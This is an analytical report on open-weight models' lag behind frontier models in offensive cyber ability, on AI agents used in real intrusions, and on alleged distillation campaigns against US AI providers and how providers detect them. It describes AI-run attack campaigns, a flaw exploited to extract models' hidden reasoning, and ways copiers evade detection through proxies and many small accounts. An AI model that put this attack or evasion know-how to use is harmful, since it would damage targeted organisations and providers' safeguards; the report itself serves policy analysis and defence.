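AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the lag of leading open-weight models at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, each testing a single skill such as reverse engineering or finding flaws in a web application. The 7-month figure comes from cyber ranges, where the agent has to plan and carry out a long attack alone. AISI mainly discusses the range "The Last Ones", a corporate network of about 20 machines with a 32-step attack path. Each model got ten runs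 of up to 100 million tokens.

CAISI uses a statistical method that places all models on one scale, even if they took different tests. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task, so if the lower-scoring model solves half the tasks of some difficulty, the higher-scoring one solves about 91%. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's cyber ability similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, as AISI had found on the narrow tasks.

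Two later or broader estimates give longer lags. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports CAISI's eight-month figure for DeepSeek's V4 Pro model, which covers all subjects, not just cyber. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports where GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, stands on the research institute Epoch AI's index of cyber ability.

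| Open-weight model | Measured by | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Cyber ranges | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Several cyber benchmarks | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | "The Last Ones" | More than 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | All subjects | About 8 |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | Cyber index | 6 to 7 |

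The Epoch figure suggests that the gap has not closed. It doesn't show that the gap has widened since July, because the index is a different test.

AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence than its narrow-task results because it has only a few ranges. A stalled run is also hard to interpret, since the model may lack the security knowledge for the next step or may have lost track of a long plan. Losing track of the plan matters more for agent distillation, because trajectories mainly teach an agent how to keep a long task going. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

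The open models cost less to run. According to AISI, a full run on a range at the developers' advertised prices cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell short of both Opus models.

### Why the same lag can hide a large gap

A lag in months is a poor measure of the difference in ability if the leading models have just improved sharply. AISI compared GLM-5.2 with models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. It warned that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

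For the next strong open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the answer depends heavily on the measure. In joint tests by AISI and CAISI (2026) in July, K3 was far behind the best US models on two measures. It reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choosing, while the best US models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

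But K3 also completed all of "The Last Ones" in one of its ten runs. Mythos Preview was the first model to do that, in April, so an open-weight developer matched the milestone in only about three months. K3 is still far behind on reliability, but an attacker who can retry cheaply may care more that it sometimes succeeds.

Tests by the security company Irregular support the same conclusion. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes K3 as substantially more reliable on long attack tasks than the open-weight models the company had tested before, partly because K3 recovered from failed approaches. On a harder set of tasks, K3 made progress but had no verified successes.

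CAISI tested the US models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which is the right way to measure what the models can do but not what a criminal can get from the public versions. Those versions have the safeguards on and may refuse most of the work, as the standard GPT-5.6 did in OpenAI's own test. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, but none of the ten exploit-development tasks. An open model could therefore be more useful to an attacker with no special access, despite its lower score.

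The closed models have since moved ahead again. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported tests on a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models took control of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

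OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the 4-to-7-month lag held, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between January and April 2027. This estimate extrapolates from two models and a handful of tests. AISI has not published a result for any open-weight model on Zero Energy.

### A test in which open models won

In November 2026, an Israeli company called A Security reported that two open-weight models had matched or beaten five closed ones at finding flaws in web applications. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a program generated the applications with planted flaws and realistic defences, so they could not have been in any model's training data. Each model then powered the company's system of four cooperating agents, which worked through the same 100 leads in three separate runs.

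Each test environment had 14 planted flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them in every run, which would be 13 flaws. GLM-5.3 and the best closed model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, each found 86% per run, which would be 12. GLM-5.3 was the only model to find every flaw at least once over the three runs. A difference of one flaw over three runs is too small to rank the models.

The difference in cost is much larger. DeepSeek's model cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, while the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85. GLM-5.3, at $10.49, was slightly more expensive than the cheapest closed model. These figures exclude the cost of finding the leads. A Security also used list prices for GLM-5.3 but recorded spending for the others.

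A Security sells AI security tools, so it benefits commercially when cheap models do well inside its system. Finding planted flaws from a list of leads is also much easier than breaking into a network and staying there, and the comparison included no model from Anthropic. The result is fair evidence that a good harness can make a cheap open model competitive on one common kind of task, but it isn't evidence about the harder work in which Kimi K3 fell far behind.

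### What attackers have done with agents

Published cases show what attackers find useful, though investigators often don't know or don't say which model an attacker used.

Attackers used **closed models** first. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes this as the first reported large-scale espionage campaign that AI conducted almost entirely. Booz Allen sells cyber defence, so it may be overstating this somewhat. Anthropic gives the campaign its maximum risk score of 100, but says the group used about as many techniques as attackers it rates as medium risk. The group stood out because an AI agent coordinated the stages of the attack. So the agent mainly replaced labour, and the attackers did not need a copied model to get that benefit.

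**Open-weight models** feature in the largest set of cases from 2026. ARTEX is a free harness for penetration testing, which means authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses. An engineer released it in the summer of 2026, and attackers soon adopted it. It has no model of its own and can connect to either closed or open ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the FBI examined installations controlled by attackers and found Chinese models the most common, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI attributed this to the models' adequate ability, low cost and lack of visible safeguards.

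The FBI linked ARTEX to the theft of personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. It also linked the tool to an attack on users of a cloud backup service, which gave access to more than 2,250 systems belonging to those users' customers. Some intrusions took less than three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* also reports a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that a Chinese group used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days.

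The FBI also says the tool lets people with minimal technical skill run complex operations. That is an investigator's assessment, and only a controlled comparison would show how much an unskilled person gains. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* that both criminals and states use ARTEX, so many of its users were presumably competent already. The number of installations doesn't settle the question either. Shivam reports in *ARTEX explained* that the security company Check Point counted 2,557 systems that had hosted the tool's control panel, but some of their owners may have been testing their own networks.

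It is also unclear how many of these attackers downloaded a model. ARTEX connects to outside model providers, and the FBI's mention of low cost suggests many users paid for a hosted service. If so, the hosts could have cut them off, as Anthropic disrupted GTG-1002.

The model is unnamed in several other cases, so they can't count as evidence about open models. Testimony published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes a suspected Chinese group that used agents with open-source tools and a memory system against Asian technology firms. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department.

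SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026) reports a finding by the security company Flashpoint that some criminals privately run custom language models without safeguards. This comes closest to the case the industry fears, but Flashpoint sells intelligence about such threats, and the custom models may not be distilled.

### Do the tests predict real attacks?

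A sceptic could object that cyber ranges are poor stand-ins for real networks. "The Last Ones" has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a planted way in. Zero Energy had no planted route and included automated protection, but no person or AI responded to the attack. AISI also turned off one Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

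Tests can also understate the risk. Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI thinks its results understate what the two OpenAI models can do, and a human working with the agent might do better. The ARTEX cases show that agents can succeed against real organisations, including with cheap models. But investigators learn mostly about intrusions that worked or left traces, so these cases don't show what share of attempts succeed.

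The two kinds of evidence are most consistent for poorly defended systems. Joint testing by AISI and CAISI found that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had initial access, and the FBI found that ARTEX was especially effective against neglected systems such as supplier portals and old services. There is much less evidence that an open-weight agent can defeat an organisation with a competent security team.

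### Do defenders gain as much?

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* cites evaluations in which GLM-5.2 compared well with closed US models on security investigation and finding vulnerabilities, at half the cost. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. Restricting open models would take such tools away from defenders who can't access the closed ones.

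The main reply to this is that defenders must install repairs as well as find flaws, and some old systems have no repair available. Haigh advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours. The FBI found that ARTEX makes noisy traffic that may set off alarms, but works so fast that defenders have little time to coordinate a response.

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders a head start, and a shorter lag leaves more of them exposed when open models catch up. Suppose that organisations take three months on average to protect themselves against a new capability, and that each unprotected organisation has the same chance of finishing in any given month. With a 10-month lag, the longest that AISI measured for 2025, about 4% would still be exposed. With a seven-month lag the figure would be about 10%, and with a four-month lag about 26%.

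Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the contest between attackers and defenders more fully. In the model, a group shut out of a powerful AI system obtains an adequate substitute at a random time, and the chance that it has one after t years is

a = 1 − e^(−λt)

where λ measures how quickly the group finds substitutes. Commey's starting values are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which are assumptions rather than measurements. After a year, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute. Publishing the model at the start would therefore give access to another 39% of the attackers and another 50% of the defenders, so it would help defenders more.

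The result is different for opportunistic attackers, who have few other ways to get a comparable model. Their λ is close to zero, so publication gives them nearly the full benefit. Commey therefore does not conclude that publishing is better. That depends on how much harm the opportunists do, how well defenders use what they get, and how much weight to give the fact that nobody can recall a published model.

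This suggests the balance differs by target. A large software company with its own security staff may well gain more from capable open models than it loses. A town's water utility has fewer people to run a defensive agent and more old equipment that nobody can patch. It also faces opportunists who previously lacked the skill to attack it.

### Would attackers miss the distilled model?

Perhaps the most serious objection to the fourth link is that attackers have other options. GTG-1002 used a closed model. The Vanguard USA describes a campaign, detected by Amazon, in which attackers stole access keys to AI models and used them to pay for the search for more keys. A state can train its own models or steal someone else's. Even casual criminals can already choose from open-weight models, so another model helps them only if it is better, cheaper or easier to run.

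A stolen key, however, is a weaker substitute for a downloaded model, because its owner can cancel it and the provider's classifiers still screen the requests. A downloaded model keeps working whatever its developer later decides. Releases are also hard to withdraw. ARTEX's developer took down the original in October 2026, but copies, local variants and a commercial version remained available.

Commey's model also gives a way to estimate how much distillation matters. The λ for each group is the sum of the rates for all its routes to a substitute, including distillation. Suppose distillation accounts for 0.2 of the sophisticated attackers' 0.95. Blocking it completely would then raise their average wait from about 12.6 months to 16. The 0.2 is invented, and the true figure depends on how much of the leading open-weight models' ability comes from copying. The delay could be longer for opportunists,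 because they mostly wait for somebody else to publish a model. If distillation brings that publication forward, it shortens their wait by the same amount and gives defenders less time to prepare.

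## What unauthorised copying has been reported, and how strong is the evidence?

How much time defenders would gain from stopping distillation depends on how much copying happens and how much the copiers gain from it. Most of the public record comes from the accusers, US AI companies and the US government. ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* traces the dispute to January 2025, when OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, a few weeks after the Chinese company released a strong model that cost little to develop. The White House AI adviser David Sacks spoke of "substantial evidence" at the time, according to Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*. The accusers began to publish figures in February 2026.

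### The first counts

That month, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had made over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the three companies bought access from proxy services, which resell it through large networks of accounts.

MiniMax made more than 13 million of the exchanges and focused on agentic coding and tool use. Moonshot made 3.4 million, mostly for agentic reasoning, coding and developing agents that operate a computer. DeepSeek made only 150,000, to collect examples of reasoning and to have Claude grade answers.

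Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence from IP addresses, shared infrastructure and metadata (the technical details attached to each request). In some cases, other companies had seen the same operators on their own platforms. The metadata led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. The timing of MiniMax's requests matched its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

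Other US companies made similar reports at about the same time. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to get access to US models. CNAS reports that Google counted over 100,000 prompts in a single campaign to extract its models' reasoning, but did not name the company responsible.

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation attack known at the time. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) dates the campaign from 22 April to 5 June. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic reported 28.8 million interactions through 25,000 accounts.

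### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July. Within days, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, said Moonshot had distilled it from Anthropic's Fable model. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, a Russian report, says he cited information held by the government. He said Moonshot had an internal platform that switched between several ways of reaching US models to avoid detection.

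Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that many researchers were unconvinced by the claims, citing a lack of evidence, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models.

Moonshot denied the claim on 21 July. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, said that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture and that K3 was not a distilled copy of an existing model. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports the company's claim that these changes make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, K2, at using added scale. It also reports that Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and had criticised K3 on other grounds, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance.

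Huang denied that K3 is a copy, but Moonshot could have designed a new architecture and still trained the model partly on Claude's outputs. Anthropic had accused Moonshot in February of collecting such outputs.

### The joint advisory

On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, and say the Chinese government was likely aware of it. They also call distillation the "core" of these companies' AI development, which is the strongest claim so far about its effect.

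The advisory is more detailed than earlier government statements, including lists of the models each company copied from. The agencies write that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and that Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun sought software engineering or coding skills. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

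The Chinese government replied the next day. The Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also accused Washington of double standards, saying that US companies' own reports show that they "extensively distill Chinese models". The Foreign Ministry credited China's progress to its technological self-reliance.

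The countercharge is partly true, since Ahmad and colleagues work for a US company, NVIDIA, and both of their teacher models were Chinese. But both models are open-weight, and the researchers openly described what they did. The US complaint concerns false accounts and broken terms of use as well as the training method, so the two cases share only the method.

One of those teacher models came from MiniMax. If MiniMax did train its models on Claude's coding sessions, some of NVIDIA's student models may have learned from Claude indirectly. CNAS expects this to happen widely among Chinese developers, who can freely distil from each other's models once one of them has acquired a US model's skills.

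### Relayed customers and a search for attack skill

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives much higher counts and attributes campaigns to seven Chinese companies since the first disclosure. The table compares its figures with those from February.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
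|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | – |
| SenseTime | – | No count | – |

The totals cover such different periods that they can't be used to rank the companies. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, for example, and Alibaba about 1.6 million. Companies can also get Claude's outputs without querying it themselves. Anthropic reports that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. It also says that MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company, probably to collect the exchanges of the service's customers.

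Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude, so people who thought they were using Kimi received Claude's answers. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests over ten days, sent through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and says that Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and used them for training. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with selected customers who were using coding harnesses. Such requests are well suited to training an agent because they contain real tasks from working programmers.

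Training may not have been the only motive. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions shortly after K3's launch because it was running out of computing capacity. A company in that position might forward requests to keep its service running. Anthropic doesn't give the dates of the ten days, so it is hard to tell whether the shortage played a part.

The case most relevant to attack-capable copies involves Z.ai, which Anthropic calls Zhipu. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to collect training data on security work from Fable. Anthropic says that Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the attempt and that Z.ai's staff gave up. They turned to another US company's top model, and to the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly as a grader, because they judged these models' safeguards to be weaker.

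If this account is right, Z.ai sought security skills directly rather than relying on ordinary coding sessions to improve them. Anthropic also reports that, in its own research, distilling a frontier model can help a student model gain dangerous abilities in cyber or biology even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. That would support the second link, from coding skill to attack skill, but Anthropic gives no scores and doesn't name the tests.

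### OpenAI's July campaign

On 30 September, OpenAI described a smaller campaign to extract its models' protected reasoning. According to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026), activity began at a low level on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI saw 16,000 requests following the same pattern from about 4,000 users. The number of suspicious users reached 15,000 before OpenAI stopped the campaign on 28 July.

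The operators exploited a flaw, since fixed, that could make a model write out reasoning that was supposed to stay hidden. Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of using a similar method on Claude. OpenAI links a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but says it doesn't know whether all the operators worked together.

According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI didn't specify how many attempts succeeded, which models the operators targeted, or how many of the users had links to Moonshot. Johnson also found no technical evidence for the attribution, and OpenAI told him it was withholding further information "for security reasons".

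This campaign can't have contributed much to K3. The peak came about a week after Moonshot launched the model, and 16,000 requests is a small number for training, especially if many of them failed. The data might have been more useful for a later version.

### What Chinese researchers published themselves

In November, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and The Straits Times published the results in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and building 10,750 bilingual training examples for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, researchers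 at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan trained a smaller model on GPT-4o's plans for coordinating programming agents.

Chinese developers' own publications are the best evidence that they train on the outputs of US models. They also show that the developers considered the practice ordinary. But these were small projects that used thousands of examples, and they don't confirm that anyone ran a covert campaign with millions of examples. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to build competing models, with exceptions, so it isn't clear that every project broke them.

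Reuters also found that Chinese policy documents encourage distillation in manufacturing but don't tell companies to distil American models. This finding doesn't go as far as the agencies' claim that Beijing probably knows about the campaigns, but it doesn't contradict it. US officials raised the campaigns with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, so Beijing has at least known of the complaint since then. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitment.

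### What outsiders can check

Nobody outside the companies can verify the counts, which come from private logs. Anthropic's September report shows that the company could publish more. For a network of fake dating apps that used Claude, it lists web domains, a server address and the app names, which other companies can look for in their own records. For the distillation campaigns, it gives numbers of accounts and dates but no such identifiers. Caution is legitimate, because publishing these details can help the operators avoid detection next time.

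The number of exchanges attributed to each company may also be less exact than it appears. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Proxy services deliberately mix many customers' requests, so a provider has to infer which company sent each one.

The agencies' lists are easier to check, and they contain at least one mistake. The advisory dates DeepSeek's copying for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the sources it lists for this period include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Neither could have contributed to the original R1, which the agencies themselves say DeepSeek released in early 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, since DeepSeek kept updating both during 2025, but in that case their dates are wrong.

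Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. Training on its outputs would not normally be adversarial distillation. These errors suggest that the agencies assembled the lists without much care, which makes the claims nobody can check less persuasive, but the errors don't show that the central accusation is false.

The government's account of K3 also differs from Anthropic's. Kratsios and the agencies name Fable as a source for K3, while Anthropic says that Moonshot's relayed requests went mostly to its Opus models and mentions Fable only in connection with Z.ai. Both could be right if Moonshot reached Fable through a cloud company, where developers may see little of what customers do, according to CNAS. Even so, data from Fable could have influenced only the last stages of K3's training, because Anthropic introduced Fable 5 in June, about five weeks before K3's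 launch.

Other evidence comes from K3's answers. Soon after the launch, users circulated a screenshot in which K3 called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, then analysed K3's answers statistically and found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. One would expect this from a model trained on Claude's conversations, but it could also come from the many conversations with Claude on the public internet, which any developer might collect by accident. If Moonshot was forwarding requests to Claude at the time, some of the answers may have been Claude's.

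In a later study, according to TecnoAndroid's Italian press report *OpenAI accusa Moonshot AI*, researchers gave K3 the first 1% of a passage of reasoning by Claude Opus 4.8. K3's own reasoning and final answer then moved clearly towards Claude's style and vocabulary. Some passages of Claude's and GPT's reasoning were up to a million times easier to extract from K3 than from the next closest model. This evidence is harder to explain away because providers hide this kind of text, so a developer is much less likely to have picked it up by accident from public web pages.

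If the result holds up, it is strong evidence that Moonshot trained K3 on reasoning from US models. It doesn't show whether Moonshot extracted the reasoning itself or bought it from a reseller, or how much K3 gained, because a model can memorise a passage without becoming noticeably more capable. Other researchers can repeat the test without Moonshot's cooperation because K3 is an open-weight model, but they can't independently check the evidence in the companies' logs.

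OpenAI and Anthropic, which are competitors with separate logs, both reported attempts to extract their models' hidden reasoning in the same months, and both linked the attempts to Moonshot. Outside researchers confirmed in an August paper that the flaw existed at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies share information about distillation, so their attributions may not be fully independent. Still, the evidence as a whole makes it very likely that Chinese companies copied on a large scale, though the exact numbers are uncertain.

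### How much of the progress does copying explain?

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "core" of the companies' development. But scale measures how much the companies collected, not how much their models improved.

The attempts that Ahmad and colleagues collected averaged between 58 and 131 turns. If every exchange were one turn of an agent's work, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would make between 99,000 and 224,000 attempts of that length, comparable to the 207,489 on which Ahmad and colleagues trained their best student. DeepSeek's 150,000 would make between 1,100 and 2,600. MiniMax could therefore have collected enough to make a large difference to a weak agent, while DeepSeek's February total looks more like a small experiment. The true numbers of attempts are lower because some exchanges were single questions or grading requests.

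CNAS makes a similar comparison in tokens but overstates the result. It cites Nathan Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, and Epoch AI's estimate that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens in the supervised fine-tuning stage of R1's training. According to CNAS, even a third of the copied tokens would exceed R1's data "by orders of magnitude". A third would be 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, which is 8 to 21 times as much. DeepSeek, one of the three companies, made less than 1% of the exchanges. That is roughly 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, less than Epoch AI's figure for R1.

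CNAS also argues that these are capable companies in a very competitive market, and that continuing to distil without a benefit would be "a remarkable strategic error". This is a good argument that distillation helps them somewhat, but weak evidence of how much, because distillation is cheap enough that a company would pay for even a modest improvement. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, MiniMax's share of Lambert's estimate would cost between $1.2 million and $3.3 million, and access through shared subscriptions would cost less. CNAS puts the cost of a large training run at hundreds of millions of dollars.

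CNAS supports the inference by quoting a Fudan University researcher who said that Chinese companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts". It also notes that China's industry for producing expert training data is small, so Chinese developers may depend on US models for such data. Both points suggest that distillation matters, but neither is a measure of how much.

CNAS acknowledges that it would be hard to measure how much distillation has helped Chinese models. An analyst would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and has access to neither the model nor the data. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question. Chinese models come closer to US ones on software and science benchmarks than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. That pattern would fit equally well if coding skill is easier to copy or if Chinese developers chose to spend their limited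 computing power on skills that customers pay for.

The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to how much a student improves when the teacher does more than provide answers to copy. Anthropic says that Xiaomi used Claude to rebuild the programming environments from recorded sessions, and that Z.ai used it to write tasks, clean data and judge answers. A few thousand well-made tasks might improve a student through reinforcement learning more than a million copied answers would, particularly if the student is already strong. A study by He and colleagues found that imitating a teacher made such a student worse.

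People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers overall. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Wildeford and Bearman, who favour sanctions against the companies, describe the size of the transfer as "unclear and disputed". They point out that mixing another model's outputs into training is a difficult research problem and doesn't always improve the result.

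Both the accusers and the accused have reasons to be biased. Anthropic argues in its February post that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on copied capabilities. It uses this claim to defend US limits on chip exports, because progress without copying would suggest that the limits had failed. Chinese companies and officials want credit for their own innovations. Wildeford and Bearman worry that the US government will overestimate China's independent ability, as it once overestimated the number of Soviet missiles. But it could also overestimate the role of copying, in which case stopping the copying would delay the next capable open-weight model by much less than the government expects.

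Anthropic could narrow the range of estimates by publishing more about its own distillation tests. It says they produced significant gains in coding, tool use and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the companies harvested, but it has not disclosed the size of those gains, the student models it used or the number of exchanges. Those figures would let outsiders at least estimate what 13 million or 151 million exchanges would be worth to a developer that starts with a strong model of its own.

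## Can a provider tell that its agent is being copied, or has been?

The accusations in the previous section rest mostly on providers' records of their own traffic, which providers search every day and can check for copying while it is happening. Once a rival has trained a model, a provider can also test it for behaviors that came from the provider's agent, but this is still mostly done in research.

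### Signs of copying in the traffic

A copier's individual requests usually look innocent. Anthropic gives an approximate example that any business might send, asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of this request arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

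The US agencies' joint advisory lists further signs, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. The table combines them with Anthropic's and gives, for each sign, an example of an honest customer who might also show it.

| Kind of sign | What the provider sees | Who else might show it |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Use around the clock with no idle periods, or a new subscription that quickly reaches its limit | A programmer who leaves an agent running overnight |
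| Repetition | Many prompts with the same structure, aimed at a few skills | A researcher running a benchmark |
| Coordination | Accounts with identical patterns, synchronised timing or shared payment methods | A company that buys subscriptions for a whole department |
| Use out of line with the subscription | Enterprise-scale traffic on one subscription, or an odd ratio of subscription use to API use | A small firm that relies heavily on one coding agent |
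| Identity | Sudden changes in the metadata that identifies the user | Someone who travels or changes computers |

Request volume is of limited use for detecting copying, because copiers spread their requests over many accounts. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February came from about 24,000 accounts, or roughly 670 each. Ahmad and colleagues measured 58 to 131 turns per software repair attempt, so 670 exchanges would cover only 5 to 12 attempts. Moonshot allegedly forwarded customer requests at an average of 56 per account over ten days. In OpenAI's July campaign, the two busiest days averaged four requests per user. Some accounts surely did far more than the average, but many would have looked like occasional customers.

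Links between accounts are therefore better evidence. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests, apparently to spread the load. Anthropic has built tools to find coordinated activity across many accounts, but proxy services make detection harder. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

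OpenAI looks for copying at two levels, according to OKdiario. Classifiers screen each request and answer for attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning, including reasoning that might leak through the data the model passes to its tools. Investigators then look for campaigns by comparing signals across requests and accounts. Screening single requests does little against a copier who wants only ordinary coding sessions.

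### What the enforcement figures mean

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that it had been acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week in response to distillation campaigns. Asianet Newsable reported that the pace increased significantly over the summer. When OpenAI confirms a violation, it acts against the whole network of accounts.

These figures show that OpenAI finds a lot of suspected copying, but not what share of all copying it catches. More closures could mean better detection or more copying. Fraudulent accounts are also easy to replace. Anthropic describes proxy networks in which a new account takes the place of each one it bans.

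A better measure is how much data copiers obtain before the provider stops them. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that, on early evidence, its new safeguards cut the data that copiers collected by 90% to 99%. Anthropic also said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign starting. Only Anthropic can check these figures, and the range is wide. A 90% cut to the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would leave 15 million, more than MiniMax's total in February, while a 99% cut would leave 1.5 million.

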